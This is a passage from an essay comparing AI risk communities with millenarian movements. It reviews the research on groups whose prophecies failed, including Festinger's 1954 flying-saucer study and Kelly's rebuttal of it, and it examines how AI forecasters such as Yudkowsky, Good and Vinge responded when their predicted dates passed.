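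Some AI risk workers put the probability of catastrophe well above 50%, so they expect one in any normal sense of the word. Yudkowsky is close to certain that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, but that claim is conditional. He could hold it and also think that governments will prevent superintelligence from being built, in which case he wouldn't be predicting the end of the world.

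A group can still count as millenarian if its leader hedges predictions. Elizabeth Clare Prophet led the Church Universal and Triumphant, which taught that spiritual beings called Ascended Masters guide the world. Many reporters wrote that she had predicted a Soviet nuclear attack for 15 March 1990, but according to Wojcik, she had given a range of dates and called that one a serious possibility. Her followers had moved to Montana, built fallout shelters and stockpiled hundreds of tons of food. Scholars of millennialism study the church as a standard case despite her hedging.

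We therefore learn more from what people do about a probability than from its size. Faced with a 20% chance of dying within ten years, one sensible person might quit her job and another might keep paying into a pension. Wessinger borrows the term *managed millennialism* from Jacqueline Stone, a scholar of Japanese religion, for believers who expect salvation soon enough for their efforts to matter but not so soon that it disrupts daily life. An AI risk worker with a mortgage and a fifteen-year timeline is in much the same position, whatever probability she gives.

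### Preventing and awaiting

The Millerites wanted Christ to come in 1844 and were heartbroken when he didn't, whereas an AI risk worker who predicts catastrophe would be delighted to be wrong. Cohn's definition therefore excludes AI risk communities, because it requires a group to expect salvation. Talmon's definition also requires salvation, but she counts some movements as millenarian even though they expect a catastrophe with no redemption after it.

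A group can be active and still count as millenarian. Talmon found that confidence in a divine plan often made believers more militant, because they thought they couldn't lose. AI risk workers, by contrast, think they can lose and that nothing guarantees anyone will find a solution in time.

Wojcik developed his category for cases closer to this. In Queens, New York, followers of the Catholic visionary Veronica Lueken believed that a comet and a third world war would kill three-quarters of mankind unless people prayed the rosary and returned to the traditional faith. They were waiting for the disaster and trying to prevent it at the same time. Prophet's followers did the same, chanting "decrees" to ward off the missiles while they stocked the shelters.

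The likeness is weaker in method. Wojcik notes that in most of his cases, prevention works only if people obey a divine or superhuman authority. Lueken's followers had no way to measure whether the rosary was holding back the comet. A researcher who trains a model not to deceive its users can test afterwards whether it still does. That doesn't prove her research will prevent a catastrophe, but she can discover some of her failures before one happens.

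A success would be harder to interpret. When the missiles didn't come, Elizabeth Clare Prophet told her church that its prayers and preparations had prevented the war. If AI turns out to be safe, some safety researchers will credit their work. Some of them may be right, but the absence of a catastrophe won't be enough to show which ones.

AI risk workers also disagree about what is at stake. Some expect that a well-controlled superintelligence would end disease and let people live among the stars. Their view comes close to avertive millennialism, though without the ritual. Others, like the effective altruists whom Brennan describes, just don't want everybody to die. At most, they count as avertive apocalypticists.

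### Nuclear disarmament and climate activism

Wojcik himself extends avertive apocalypticism to secular campaigners. He discusses Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which argued that a nuclear war would end civilization and that people could prevent one by disarming. He puts Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* in the same group. None of these works depends on ritual, so they don't meet the definition that opens his chapter. If they belong anyway, the category covers any public warning of a great disaster that people could still prevent, including both the Aetherius Society's warnings and Gore's film.

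Thelot's six-step pattern for millenarian stories is similarly broad: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. AI fits it, with mass unemployment as the trials and the alignment researcher as the rescuer. But climate activism fits about as well. The world is polluted, scientists issue warnings, storms and famines follow, survival is in doubt, clean energy arrives, and people live in balance with nature. Thelot even counts scientists who divert an asteroid at the last moment as a secular form of divine intervention, so the work of an observatory that tracks asteroids would also fit part of the pattern.

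The stricter definitions do much better on this test. Wessinger requires that the expected change remove the unpleasant limits of human life. Schell's readers didn't expect that of nuclear disarmament, since people would still get cancer, quarrel and die. Cutting carbon emissions wouldn't remove those limits either. Kurzweil expects the singularity to remove them, which is a good reason to put him closer to the Millerites than to Gore.

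Wojcik also distinguishes among environmentalists. He groups some radicals, who think the collapse of society is both inevitable and necessary for the earth's renewal, with the Millerites as people who don't want to avert the catastrophe. Thelot claims that the cataclysm in AI stories is likewise a necessary step to paradise. That might describe someone who welcomes the upheaval because of what will follow, but it misdescribes AI risk workers, who don't want the cataclysm and are trying to prevent it.

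An AI risk worker who wants only to survive is therefore in the same position as someone who marched against nuclear weapons in 1982. None of the four definitions depends on whether the danger is real, so it doesn't matter here that the warheads existed while superintelligence is still a prediction. Anyone who calls this AI risk worker a millenarian has to say the same of the marcher, or point to a difference in how the two live that justifies treating them differently.

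## What happens to a group when its prophecy fails

Researchers who studied groups whose prophecies failed mostly didn't find that believers became more fervent, though many people assume they do. The assumption comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood in 1954. If the assumption were right, we might expect AI forecasters who miss a date to recruit harder afterwards. But even the 1954 group may not have become more fervent.

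### Dorothy Martin's flood

Dorothy Martin was a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, who believed that beings from space wrote messages through her hand. In 1954 they told her that a great flood would come on 21 December and that saucers would pick up her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Festinger's team read about the group in a newspaper and, along with several paid observers, joined it by posing as believers.

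According to the psychologists, the group had made only a brief effort to attract followers in late summer, and it turned most reporters away. On the night of 20 December, members removed all the metal from their clothes and waited for a saucer that never came. Early the next morning, Martin received a message, later known as the Christmas message, that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided the press now contacted it, and they announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve in case the saucers came a few days late.

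Festinger attributed the change to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own acts. Laughead had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, so he could not easily dismiss its failure. A believer in that position can reduce the discomfort by finding an excuse for the failure, and can reduce it further by winning converts, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it.

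Festinger's team didn't expect every failed prediction to have this effect. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, list the five conditions that have to hold first:

1. Members believe the prediction with deep conviction.
2. They have committed themselves to it by doing something important that is hard to undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it clearly.
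4. Undeniable evidence shows that it was wrong.
5. Members have the support of fellow believers.

The third condition alone rules out a lot of people, since no particular morning can refute someone who expects the end "soon".

### Kelly's rebuttal

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's papers, some of which had only recently become open to researchers. He concluded that the book's central claims were false and that Festinger and his coauthors knew it.

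The claim that the group recruited more after the prophecy failed depends on it having recruited little before, but Kelly found plenty of earlier recruiting. In the spring of 1954, Martin received several messages telling her to gather followers, including one to "spread the news". She taught her beliefs to local schoolchildren, and parent-teacher groups objected. Festinger's team wrote that apparently none of the more than fifty people who received Laughead's August announcement had published it, but *Roundhouse* magazine printed it in September and ran a sequel in October.

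Festinger's team also treated two similar visits differently. In early December, Martin and another believer spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a salesman of cemetery plots who had called on her. On 18 December, she lectured a visiting air force sergeant for more than an hour and a half. The team placed the salesman's visit in a period of little recruiting but used the sergeant's to show how much energy the group was putting into recruiting.

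Several of Kelly's most striking quotations are weaker evidence than the rest because they date from 18 and 19 December. The saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so a defender of Festinger could count the quotations as recruiting after a disappointment. The spring messages came before that failure, so this defence does not apply to them.

The group dissolved soon after the predicted flood failed to arrive. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Martin later took the name Sister Thedra and attracted new followers, who compiled 24 volumes of her teachings. These followers would have been receptive to the story that God had cancelled the flood, but Kelly found no defence of the prophecy or the Christmas message in those volumes.

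Kelly calls this recanting, which is a little strong, since Martin and Laughead were partly claiming that they had meant something else, a common way to defend a failed prophecy. Kelly also found no record that either of the Laugheads ever formally gave up the belief.

The historian Aaron Gulyas raised a related objection in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. He thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. In May 1955 the Laugheads were waiting for another saucer, this time on the word of a different psychic. Kelly answers that Festinger's team didn't expect disappointed Millerites to give up Christianity, so a general belief in UFOs shouldn't count as persistence here. Kelly is right about what the theory requires, but the failed prophecy apparently didn't change these three believers' outlook very much.

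Readers had reason to doubt *When Prophecy Fails* even without the archive. The book reports that of 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan, only eight were heavily committed and eighteen could hardly be called members. Yet a year later, Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely" in Martin's messages.

### What the observers did

The most damaging evidence in the archive concerns the researchers' conduct. According to The Debrief, they and their paid observers made up about a third of the group. One observer, Elizabeth Williams, introduced herself with an invented dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood. She later pretended to channel messages from space for another member. Martin was impressed that people with such stories kept turning up, and took it as independent confirmation.

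Riecken had the most influence. Martin called him Brother Henry, asked him for messages, and told him shortly before the date that he was God's favourite son. Riecken wrote in his notes that he could have taken over the movement if he had brought it any message.

In the early hours of 21 December, with no saucer in sight, Martin produced an obscure message and said it must have come from a very high density. "Pretty dense all right," Riecken replied, and went outside. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling to believe and asked for help, and Laughead gave a long speech about faith. "I've cut every bridge," he said. "I've turned my back on the world." He said he couldn't let himself doubt. Riecken went back in looking ecstatic and announced that his own doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began writing the Christmas message.

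Laughead's speech and the Christmas message were both important evidence for the theory. Both came just after a man the group revered had expressed doubt, and the message came after he had taken it back. They are therefore weak evidence of what the group would have done if that man had stayed in Minneapolis.

Baggio and Amouroux (2026) answered Kelly in *When Criticism Fails*, published in the same journal as his article. They accept that Riecken held a special position and that the book may contain distortions, but deny that the archive proves intentional misconduct. They quote five passages in which Riecken denied receiving messages or avoided interpreting them. They suggest that his remark about density could have been a slip by a tired, bored man at four in the morning, and that his ecstatic return could have been an attempt to distract people from it. They also found no support for Kelly's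 statement that Riecken had rejected the earlier message as inadequate.

Their caution about motive is fair, but it matters more for the psychologists' reputations than for what we can learn about failed prophecies, because a mistake would have affected the group as much as a deliberate act. Baggio and Amouroux also don't discuss Williams's fake messages or the interviews Riecken obtained in January by posing as an "earthly verifier" for the space beings. They concede that Kelly's broader thesis may be correct, and neither they nor Gulyas offers evidence that the group held together or recruited more.

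### Other groups whose dates passed

*Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) retells a 1962 study in which Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden tested Festinger's hypothesis on an American Pentecostal group. Its prophet, whom they called Mrs. Shepard, seemed to have predicted an imminent nuclear war. About 135 members went into fallout shelters on 4 July and stayed for 42 days. When they came out, she asked whether they had had victory, and they answered together, "Yes, praise the Lord!"

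Members were as committed as Festinger's theory required, and they kept their faith. But they showed no sign of recruiting harder, even with reporters watching them. They tried to understand what had happened, went back to the recorded prophecies, and decided that these had never predicted an imminent attack. They believed God had been testing them and using them to warn the world. The case is an imperfect test because a prophecy that members could reinterpret in this way probably wasn't specific enough to meet the third condition.

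Robert Balch and colleagues had a much better test in Montana. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor imprisoned for sexually molesting a fifteen-year-old patient, had a revelation in prison that he was a figure promised in the Bible, and he later founded a small Baha'i sect. He predicted that a nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980. His followers built shelters, wrote books to prove the prediction, and handed out thousands of leaflets. Balch and two students spent the night in the shelters with them. Over the next sixteen years, the researchers observed the sect in four studies and interviewed dozens of members and several people who had left.

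The group met all five conditions in 1980, yet its members stopped recruiting. At the first meeting after the failure, Jensen told them to teach the faith as never before and brought a large box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took one. Attendance dropped sharply, and the branches in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded. Even so, nobody defected for six months, and those who eventually left usually blamed quarrels over doctrine or personalities.

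Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, went on setting dates, twenty of them by 1995. Jensen expected Halley's comet to start breaking up over the earth in 1986. Chase predicted smaller disasters, mainly a nuclear bomb in New York. When terrorists bombed the World Trade Center with ordinary explosives in February 1993, three months after one of Chase's dates, he used a verse in Daniel about "a season and a time" to count the attack as a success. After several more of his predictions failed, he claimed "a 100 percent track record".

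The two leaders behaved roughly as Festinger would have predicted. After each failure, they sent out press releases insisting they had been right, and they urged members to recruit. But ordinary members made hardly any preparations for the comet, and on the morning after it failed to hit the earth, they went to work or took care of their children. Anyone who knew the group only from its press releases would have thought its fervour had never faded.

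Members had also learned to prepare explanations before the predicted date. In 1980 they explained the failure afterwards as a test of faith. In 1986 some of them suggested beforehand that God might be testing them again, or that Jensen could be mistaken because he was only a man. By the 1990s the leaders were hedging in advance too. These disclaimers limited the dissonance a failure would cause, because it is easier to accept the failure of a prediction one has already expressed doubts about.

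By 1996, Balch and colleagues found only one member who still emphasized the predictions much, and he planned to leave if there was no nuclear war by 2000. The others still believed in Jensen's mission. They had a television show, a choir, and a council that argued endlessly over administrative details. More people were leaving by then, but because of doctrinal disputes and the council's intrusion into their private lives rather than the failed predictions. Former council members thought the leaders had created some of the new activities to keep people motivated as the predictions became less compelling. However, the researchers found no evidence that the failures of the 1990s had directly caused the change.

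Jehovah's Witnesses are a useful comparison because they are a large organisation that has predicted the end several times. Joseph Zygmunt reviewed their recruiting in a 1970 study, and in 1989 Richard Singelenberg studied Dutch Witnesses who had expected the end in 1975. According to Kelly, both found that failed predictions hurt recruiting, which contradicts Festinger. The Witnesses still have millions of members, however.

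In a 2007 essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky offered another reason to expect more fervour. When a prophecy fails, the doubters leave first, so those who remain are more extreme on average. Suppose ten members rate their confidence from 1 to 10, one at each level, and everyone below 6 leaves. Average confidence rises from 5.5 to 8, although nobody has changed their mind. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on LessWrong, notes that the essay relies on Festinger's book, which Kelly disputes, and so may need revising.

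The arithmetic doesn't depend on what happened in Oak Park, but it assumes that the people who stay don't become less confident. In Jensen's sect they did become less confident, and those who had lived through the failures of the 1980s were the least likely to take the later predictions seriously.

### Do groups usually survive?

Melton thinks that Festinger's team misunderstood what holds millenarian groups together. Outsiders notice the prediction because it is the strangest thing about the group, but members also share a worldview, rituals and friendships that outlast the predicted date. He argues that for the group, prophecy seldom fails, because believers replace the visible event they expected with an invisible one, a process he calls *spiritualization*. Hiram Edson did this for the Millerites when he reinterpreted the event predicted for 1844 as having happened in heaven instead of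 on earth.

Melton's fullest example is the Universal Link, a network of groups in Europe and America. A visionary in England had promised its members a revelation "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. Most expected something everyone could see. When nothing happened, a member in Michigan said that people should have looked for the prophecy's inner meaning. A year later she reported that a great outpouring of cosmic energy was under way, which nobody could disprove because the energy was invisible.

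Believers also need to repair their group, which Melton calls *reaffirmation*. After the disappointment of 1844, Edson's companions prayed together and then set out to comfort other Adventists, not to convert the public. Melton thinks such trials "tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups".

The followers of Joanna Southcott, an English prophet, show that a new explanation can be safer than a new date. In 1814, aged 64, Southcott announced that she would give birth to a messiah named Shiloh. Several doctors confirmed the pregnancy, but no baby came, and she died soon after the symptoms disappeared. Most of her followers stayed. George Turner told them that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, which no one could check. He then predicted that the child would return in 1820, and lost his credibility when it didn't. His rival John Wroe said the return would follow a period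 of testing but didn't say how long it would last, and some of Wroe's followers were presumably still waiting when Melton wrote.

The sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed the field in 1999 and also concluded that many groups survive a failed prophecy, which is a weaker claim than that most do. He cautioned against relying on Martin's group as evidence because so many of its adherents were covert researchers.

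In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2023) argues that both reviews were wrong and that the most common outcome in the published cases is the death of the group. In his later article, he reports that of the five groups Melton had used as examples of survival, two fell apart immediately, one lost a great many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth. Both Melton and Dawson had counted Martin's own group as a survivor. Dawson also included the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, a Canadian group, although his own source acknowledged that it was already defunct.

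Kelly's other argument is that researchers who study failed prophecies in retrospect are more likely to hear about groups that still exist, which is a form of *survivorship bias*. Suppose, with invented figures, that prophecies fail in 100 groups and 80 of them dissolve. If researchers learn of half the surviving groups but only one in twenty of the dissolved ones, they will study ten survivors and four dissolved groups. They will conclude that about 71% of groups survive (10 ÷ 14), when the true figure is 20%.

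This is a serious objection to Melton's claim that failure tends to strengthen groups, but the claim that failure usually ends a group is harder to accept. The published cases Kelly uses aren't a random sample of groups either, and small groups break up for many reasons. Kelly cites a historian who found that local saucer clubs in the 1950s came and went quickly, some within a few months. Martin had also fled Chicago under threat of commitment to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. Martin's group might have broken up by the summer even if she had never predicted a flood. To separate the effect of a failed prophecy from ordinary turnover, we'd need to compare groups that set a date with similar groups that didn't.

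The answer also depends on what we count as survival. Festinger's team wrote that the Millerites had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845, and Melton replied that they had several million living heirs. *When Rituals Fail* describes a movement in turmoil, with many members leaving in disillusionment. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a movement can lose many members and still leave a remnant that grows into a large church. But the founders of that church are a poor guide to what a typical believer does after a failed prophecy.

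### Two experiments

Case studies rarely show how firmly people believed before a prophecy failed, because anyone can say that the world is about to end. The economist Ned Augenblick and colleagues used offers of money to measure belief. Harold Camping, a Christian radio broadcaster in California, had predicted the Rapture for 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, the researchers offered some of his followers a choice between $5 now and a larger sum, up to $500, a few weeks later. They made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but hadn't accepted Camping's date.

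The Adventists generally wanted only a few dollars extra to wait. Nearly all of Camping's followers took $5 right away, even when they could have had $500 by waiting. *The Economics of Faith* (2016) reported that they behaved like people who thought money would be useless to them after 21 May. The sample was small, and someone with doubts might still have taken the $5 to avoid looking faithless. But the results are hard to explain if most of them privately doubted the prophecy.

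The belief was sincere, but it still gave way to events. Camping first reinterpreted the prophecy, saying that a spiritual judgment had taken place in May, and gave 21 October as the new date for the physical end. When that date passed too, he admitted his error and stopped setting dates.

The other experiment tested dissonance in the laboratory. In the classic *induced compliance* procedure, researchers get people to write an essay against their own opinion. They tell some participants they are free to refuse and give others little choice. Those who felt free can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so according to the theory they should feel more dissonance and shift their opinions further toward the essay.

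In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, reporting an experiment with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories. People who freely chose to argue against their own view did not change their attitudes significantly more than people given little choice. Those who argued against their own view did end up closer to the opposing view than people who wrote about something neutral, but they may have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments.

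The result removes one of the main supports for Festinger's theory but doesn't refute it. Psychologists also test dissonance in other ways, and Gulyas doesn't think the flaws in the Martin study undermine the general concept. Writing an essay for an experimenter is also very different from losing a job over a predicted flood. Still, nobody should now treat dissonance as a proven law of how disappointed groups behave.

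### What to expect after a failed prophecy

We should no longer assume by default that a group will recruit harder after its prophecy fails. Of the groups that researchers watched closely, the Pentecostals recruited no harder, Jensen's followers stopped recruiting, and Martin's group had been recruiting all along. Ordinary believers usually seem to react with some mixture of confusion, excuses and lost enthusiasm, and those who stay often turn to other parts of their religion. Leaders are more likely to insist publicly that they were right, perhaps because they have more to lose.

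Complete collapse is also common enough to be unsurprising. *When Rituals Fail* gives another example, the decline of the Ghost Dance among the Cherokee, which scholars have attributed partly to the failure of a predicted hailstorm that was supposed to destroy the earth. But no one knows what share of groups collapse, because no one has a list of all the groups whose prophecies failed.

Kelly suggests that a group is more likely to survive a failed prophecy if it derived the date from a source many people already accept, such as the Bible, than if its leader claimed psychic powers or a private revelation. A Millerite could decide that Miller had misread Daniel and go on trusting Daniel, but Martin's followers had only her word for the flood. Chase made good use of this distinction when he said that he and Jensen weren't prophets and were merely interpreting scripture.

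The cases fit this only loosely. Southcott claimed visions and a miraculous pregnancy, and she still had followers long after her death. Jensen appealed to the Bible but also to a presence he said had spoken to him in prison. Bible-based movements such as the Millerites and the Witnesses were also far larger than Martin's circle, so they could lose most of their members and still carry on. With so few cases, we can't separate the effect of the prophecy's source from the effect of the group's size.

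Melton's explanation, that groups survive when members share more than a prediction, has better support from Jensen's sect, whose members stopped caring about the dates but kept coming to meetings. It may also help explain why Martin's group didn't last. Many of her followers had believed in flying saucers and spiritual masters before they met her and could keep believing in them without her. Some returned to the wider UFO scene, which had plenty of other psychics.

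## What AI communities did when predicted dates passed

Several well-known dates for superhuman machines have passed. No AI group is known to have stayed up the night before one of them, as Dorothy Martin's followers did when they expected a flying saucer. The people who had set the dates mostly said nothing when they passed, and some had by then changed their minds about other parts of the prediction.

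### Dates that have passed

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether people exchanging typed messages with it could tell it from a human. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) says he estimated that machines would pass about 30% of the time by 2000. Turing died in 1954, long before that date passed without machines reaching that rate. Chatbots that could do so appeared a little over twenty years after 2000.

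The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, which gave artificial intelligence its name, expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines their forecast in detail, as one of five. When the summer ended, the organizers kept doing AI research, as scientists usually do when a grant proposal turns out to be too optimistic.

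In 1965 I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In biographical notes from 1998, he suspected that the machine would mean human extinction, though he had once written that human survival depended on building it early. Good lived until 2009, but he had no followers who had arranged their lives around the year 2000, so hardly anyone was disappointed when the date passed.

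Eliezer Yudkowsky's early dates are a better test, because he helped found an organisation to act on them. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he proposed building a self-improving AI before anyone could develop advanced nanotechnology, machines that assemble things atom by atom. He thought nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened, and he wanted a smarter-than-human mind in place to prevent that. His target for finishing the AI was 2010, and preferably 2005.

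Yudkowsky wrote that 2010 was a deadline, not the most likely date. He put his forecasts in an appendix, which estimates when each technology would arrive if work continued at the current rate and no singularity came first. On those assumptions, he expected AI in 2020. For nanotechnology, he gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2012, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and a 95% chance between 2002 and 2020. He had relied partly on Eric Drexler, the best-known theorist of nanotechnology, who had predicted 2015. Yudkowsky then moved the 50% date to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and new investment.

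He gave roughly even odds on nanotechnology by 2010, so its absence that year was not a serious miss. But it still had not arrived by 2020, when his widest range ended, and he had left only 5% for all dates outside that range. If he split the 5% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave a 2.5% chance that nanotechnology would not arrive by 2020.

Yudkowsky was also too confident about his own project. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes a 2001 prediction that his team's final AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The tiny team had started on a new programming language called Flare, whose documentation opened with a foreword titled "Earth Needs Flare".

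Yudkowsky soon revised the plan, and his first big revision made the goal look easier to reach. He had originally thought that a private effort would be too slow and that an open-source AI industry would have to grow up around the project. After he and others set up the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added notes calling much of the plan obsolete. He now thought that a private research team might succeed with fewer resources.

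Yudkowsky later retracted his early plans, mainly because they ignored how hard it would be to make an AI safe and were therefore dangerous. In 2008 he published a series of essays about his mistakes. One of them, *Raised in Technophilia*, describes how at nine he read Jerry Pournelle's replies to people who predicted famine and wanted to regulate nuclear power, and grew up with a clear idea of who the good guys were. Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. However, Yudkowsky said much less about why he had expected a handful of programmers to succeed by 2010 than about the danger of his plans.

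Yudkowsky seems to have let the date lapse. In 2005 he was still describing the kind of brilliant programmers he wanted for a small team that would build an AI. In a later Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he spoke of "an unknown deadline". Nobody appears to have followed up with the members of his singularitarian mailing list to find out whether they noticed the date or what they thought in 2010.

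Yudkowsky first expected AI to save humanity from being killed by nanotechnology, and later expected AI itself to kill everyone. A critic could fairly say that he replaced one apocalypse with another. Disappointment over a failed date can't explain the change, because he was already worried about unsafe AI several years before 2010. The change better fits a partial likeness to millenarian movements, since his reasons and forecasts changed but he still believed the world was in imminent danger.

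### Garfinkel's review and the replies

In 2022, a new prediction prompted Ben Garfinkel to publish his review on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yudkowsky had said in an essay known as "Death with Dignity" that humanity was virtually certain to die from misaligned AI. Garfinkel worried that readers were accepting this because of who had written it. He argued that they should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of other smart people who had spent a long time on the subject.

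Garfinkel treats the nanotechnology and AI dates as fairly clear misses. His other examples are more debatable. In one, a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team using a few deep insights to build "a brain in a box in a basement", which would then improve itself and transform the world. He thought this would take little computing power. AI has since advanced by using enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had emphasized more. Garfinkel adds that Hanson also made a mistake when he praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.

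Garfinkel also complained that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. If anything, Yudkowsky wrote as though he had a very good forecasting record.

Garfinkel's review doesn't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong, because its examples were, as Garfinkel said from the start, cherry-picked. In later reflections on the post, he explained that he had been reading old papers and mailing lists to learn the community's history, had formed a low opinion of Yudkowsky's record, and had used the cases that came to mind first. He also conceded that he hadn't done enough to support his main claim about deference, but he stood by the narrower claim that the record suggests a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

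Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, downvoted the post and wrote a long reply. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but argued that people who do pioneering work will get things wrong, and that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made a big claim. He thought the reason to listen to someone like Yudkowsky was to learn which ideas to take seriously, and that his exact probabilities mattered much less.

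This argument gives good reason to read Yudkowsky but little reason to adopt his numbers. Another commenter pointed out that some decisions depend on the numbers. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000, whereas if the chance is 50%, it matters in half of them.

Ngo also said that effective altruists had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and he considered this better evidence than anything in the review. The shift is hard to interpret, because it would have happened whether good arguments had persuaded them or they had simply deferred to him. Garfinkel thought deference was part of it, because "Death with Dignity" drew a strong reaction without containing any significant new argument.

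Others excused the nanotechnology prediction as a youthful error, no worse than a dumb high school essay. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he last revised the essay that contained it. Garfinkel replied that few people that age decide a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. The old prediction also closely resembles the current one, which makes it more relevant than, say, a bad school essay about nuclear power.

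One commenter was surprised that the forum's rules allowed the post. Others answered that banning such criticism would be worse for the community. Garfinkel also found that newer members often didn't know about the early failed predictions, even though the documents had been online for twenty years.

### What 95 predictions have in common

Yudkowsky's institute had already helped produce a broader study of failed AI forecasts. Two of its researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Armstrong and Sotala found that 95 of these gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range given.

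The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years. But more than a third of the predictions (34 of the 95) put AI between 16 and 25 years after they were made. The fifteen that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One popular explanation is that a date twenty years away is near enough to make the work seem important, but far enough away that predictors won't be proved wrong during their present careers.

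The study also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, but this finding resulted from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing how each person reached their prediction as showing whether the person was an expert. Several people, including Kurzweil and Good, were on both sides of the comparison. Both authors agreed that they had made an error.

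Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by type of author. The share that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else, half of whose predictions were more than 75 years ahead. The clustering therefore remained after the correction, but it was strongest among AGI researchers and futurists. They may have known more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to go into these fields.

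If one person in a database says in 1970 that AI is twenty years off, and someone else says the same in 2000, that doesn't show that either of them changed their prediction. This differs from the case of the sect leader Leland Jensen and his deputy, who moved their own dates for disaster. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 for decades.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested a more personal kind of wishful thinking, the *Maes-Garreau law*, which holds that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, a *Wired* editor (not the Kelly who re-examined Festinger's study), named it after the writer Joel Garreau and Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes had taken people who publicly predicted that we would copy our minds into computers and compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy. The dates reportedly matched in every case, but nobody kept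 the data.

The Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, fits actual AI predictions poorly. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* compared predictors' ages with how long they thought AI would take. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted AI for that year, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a 70-year-old a wait of ten, so the predicted wait should fall steeply with age. The correlation was −0.017, which is close to zero.

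These tests count against only the exact version of the law. A 40-year-old who expects AI in twenty years still expects to see it, and Kelly's small search found many people who predicted the singularity within their lifetimes. AI Impacts also suggests that the law might hold for predictions of mind uploading or the singularity, which could save a person from death more directly than human-level AI would. That exception matters here because singularitarians were hoping for those things.

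### Dates still open

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the term "singularity", was unusually careful about his date. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he wrote that this range still seemed reasonable. The original thirty years ended in 2023, and Vinge died the following year, before the range ended.

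In the 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge described what the world would look like if he was wrong about the singularity. He listed possible symptoms: large software projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it, demand for faster hardware would disappear, and computers would stop improving. He imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where the singularity was. He still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

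Some of Jensen's followers also prepared for failure, but with an excuse that would have preserved their faith whatever happened. Vinge described evidence that would count against his belief and that people could look for well before 2030.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's date is a little later. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) made a case that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century, or by about 2033. Kurzweil's dates of 2029, originally for a computer passing the Turing test, and 2045 haven't passed either. Until these dates pass, we can't use them to study how people respond when a prediction fails.

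### Festinger's conditions applied to the missed dates

Festinger's team expected renewed fervour only where five conditions held. None of the three best-documented misses meets all of them.

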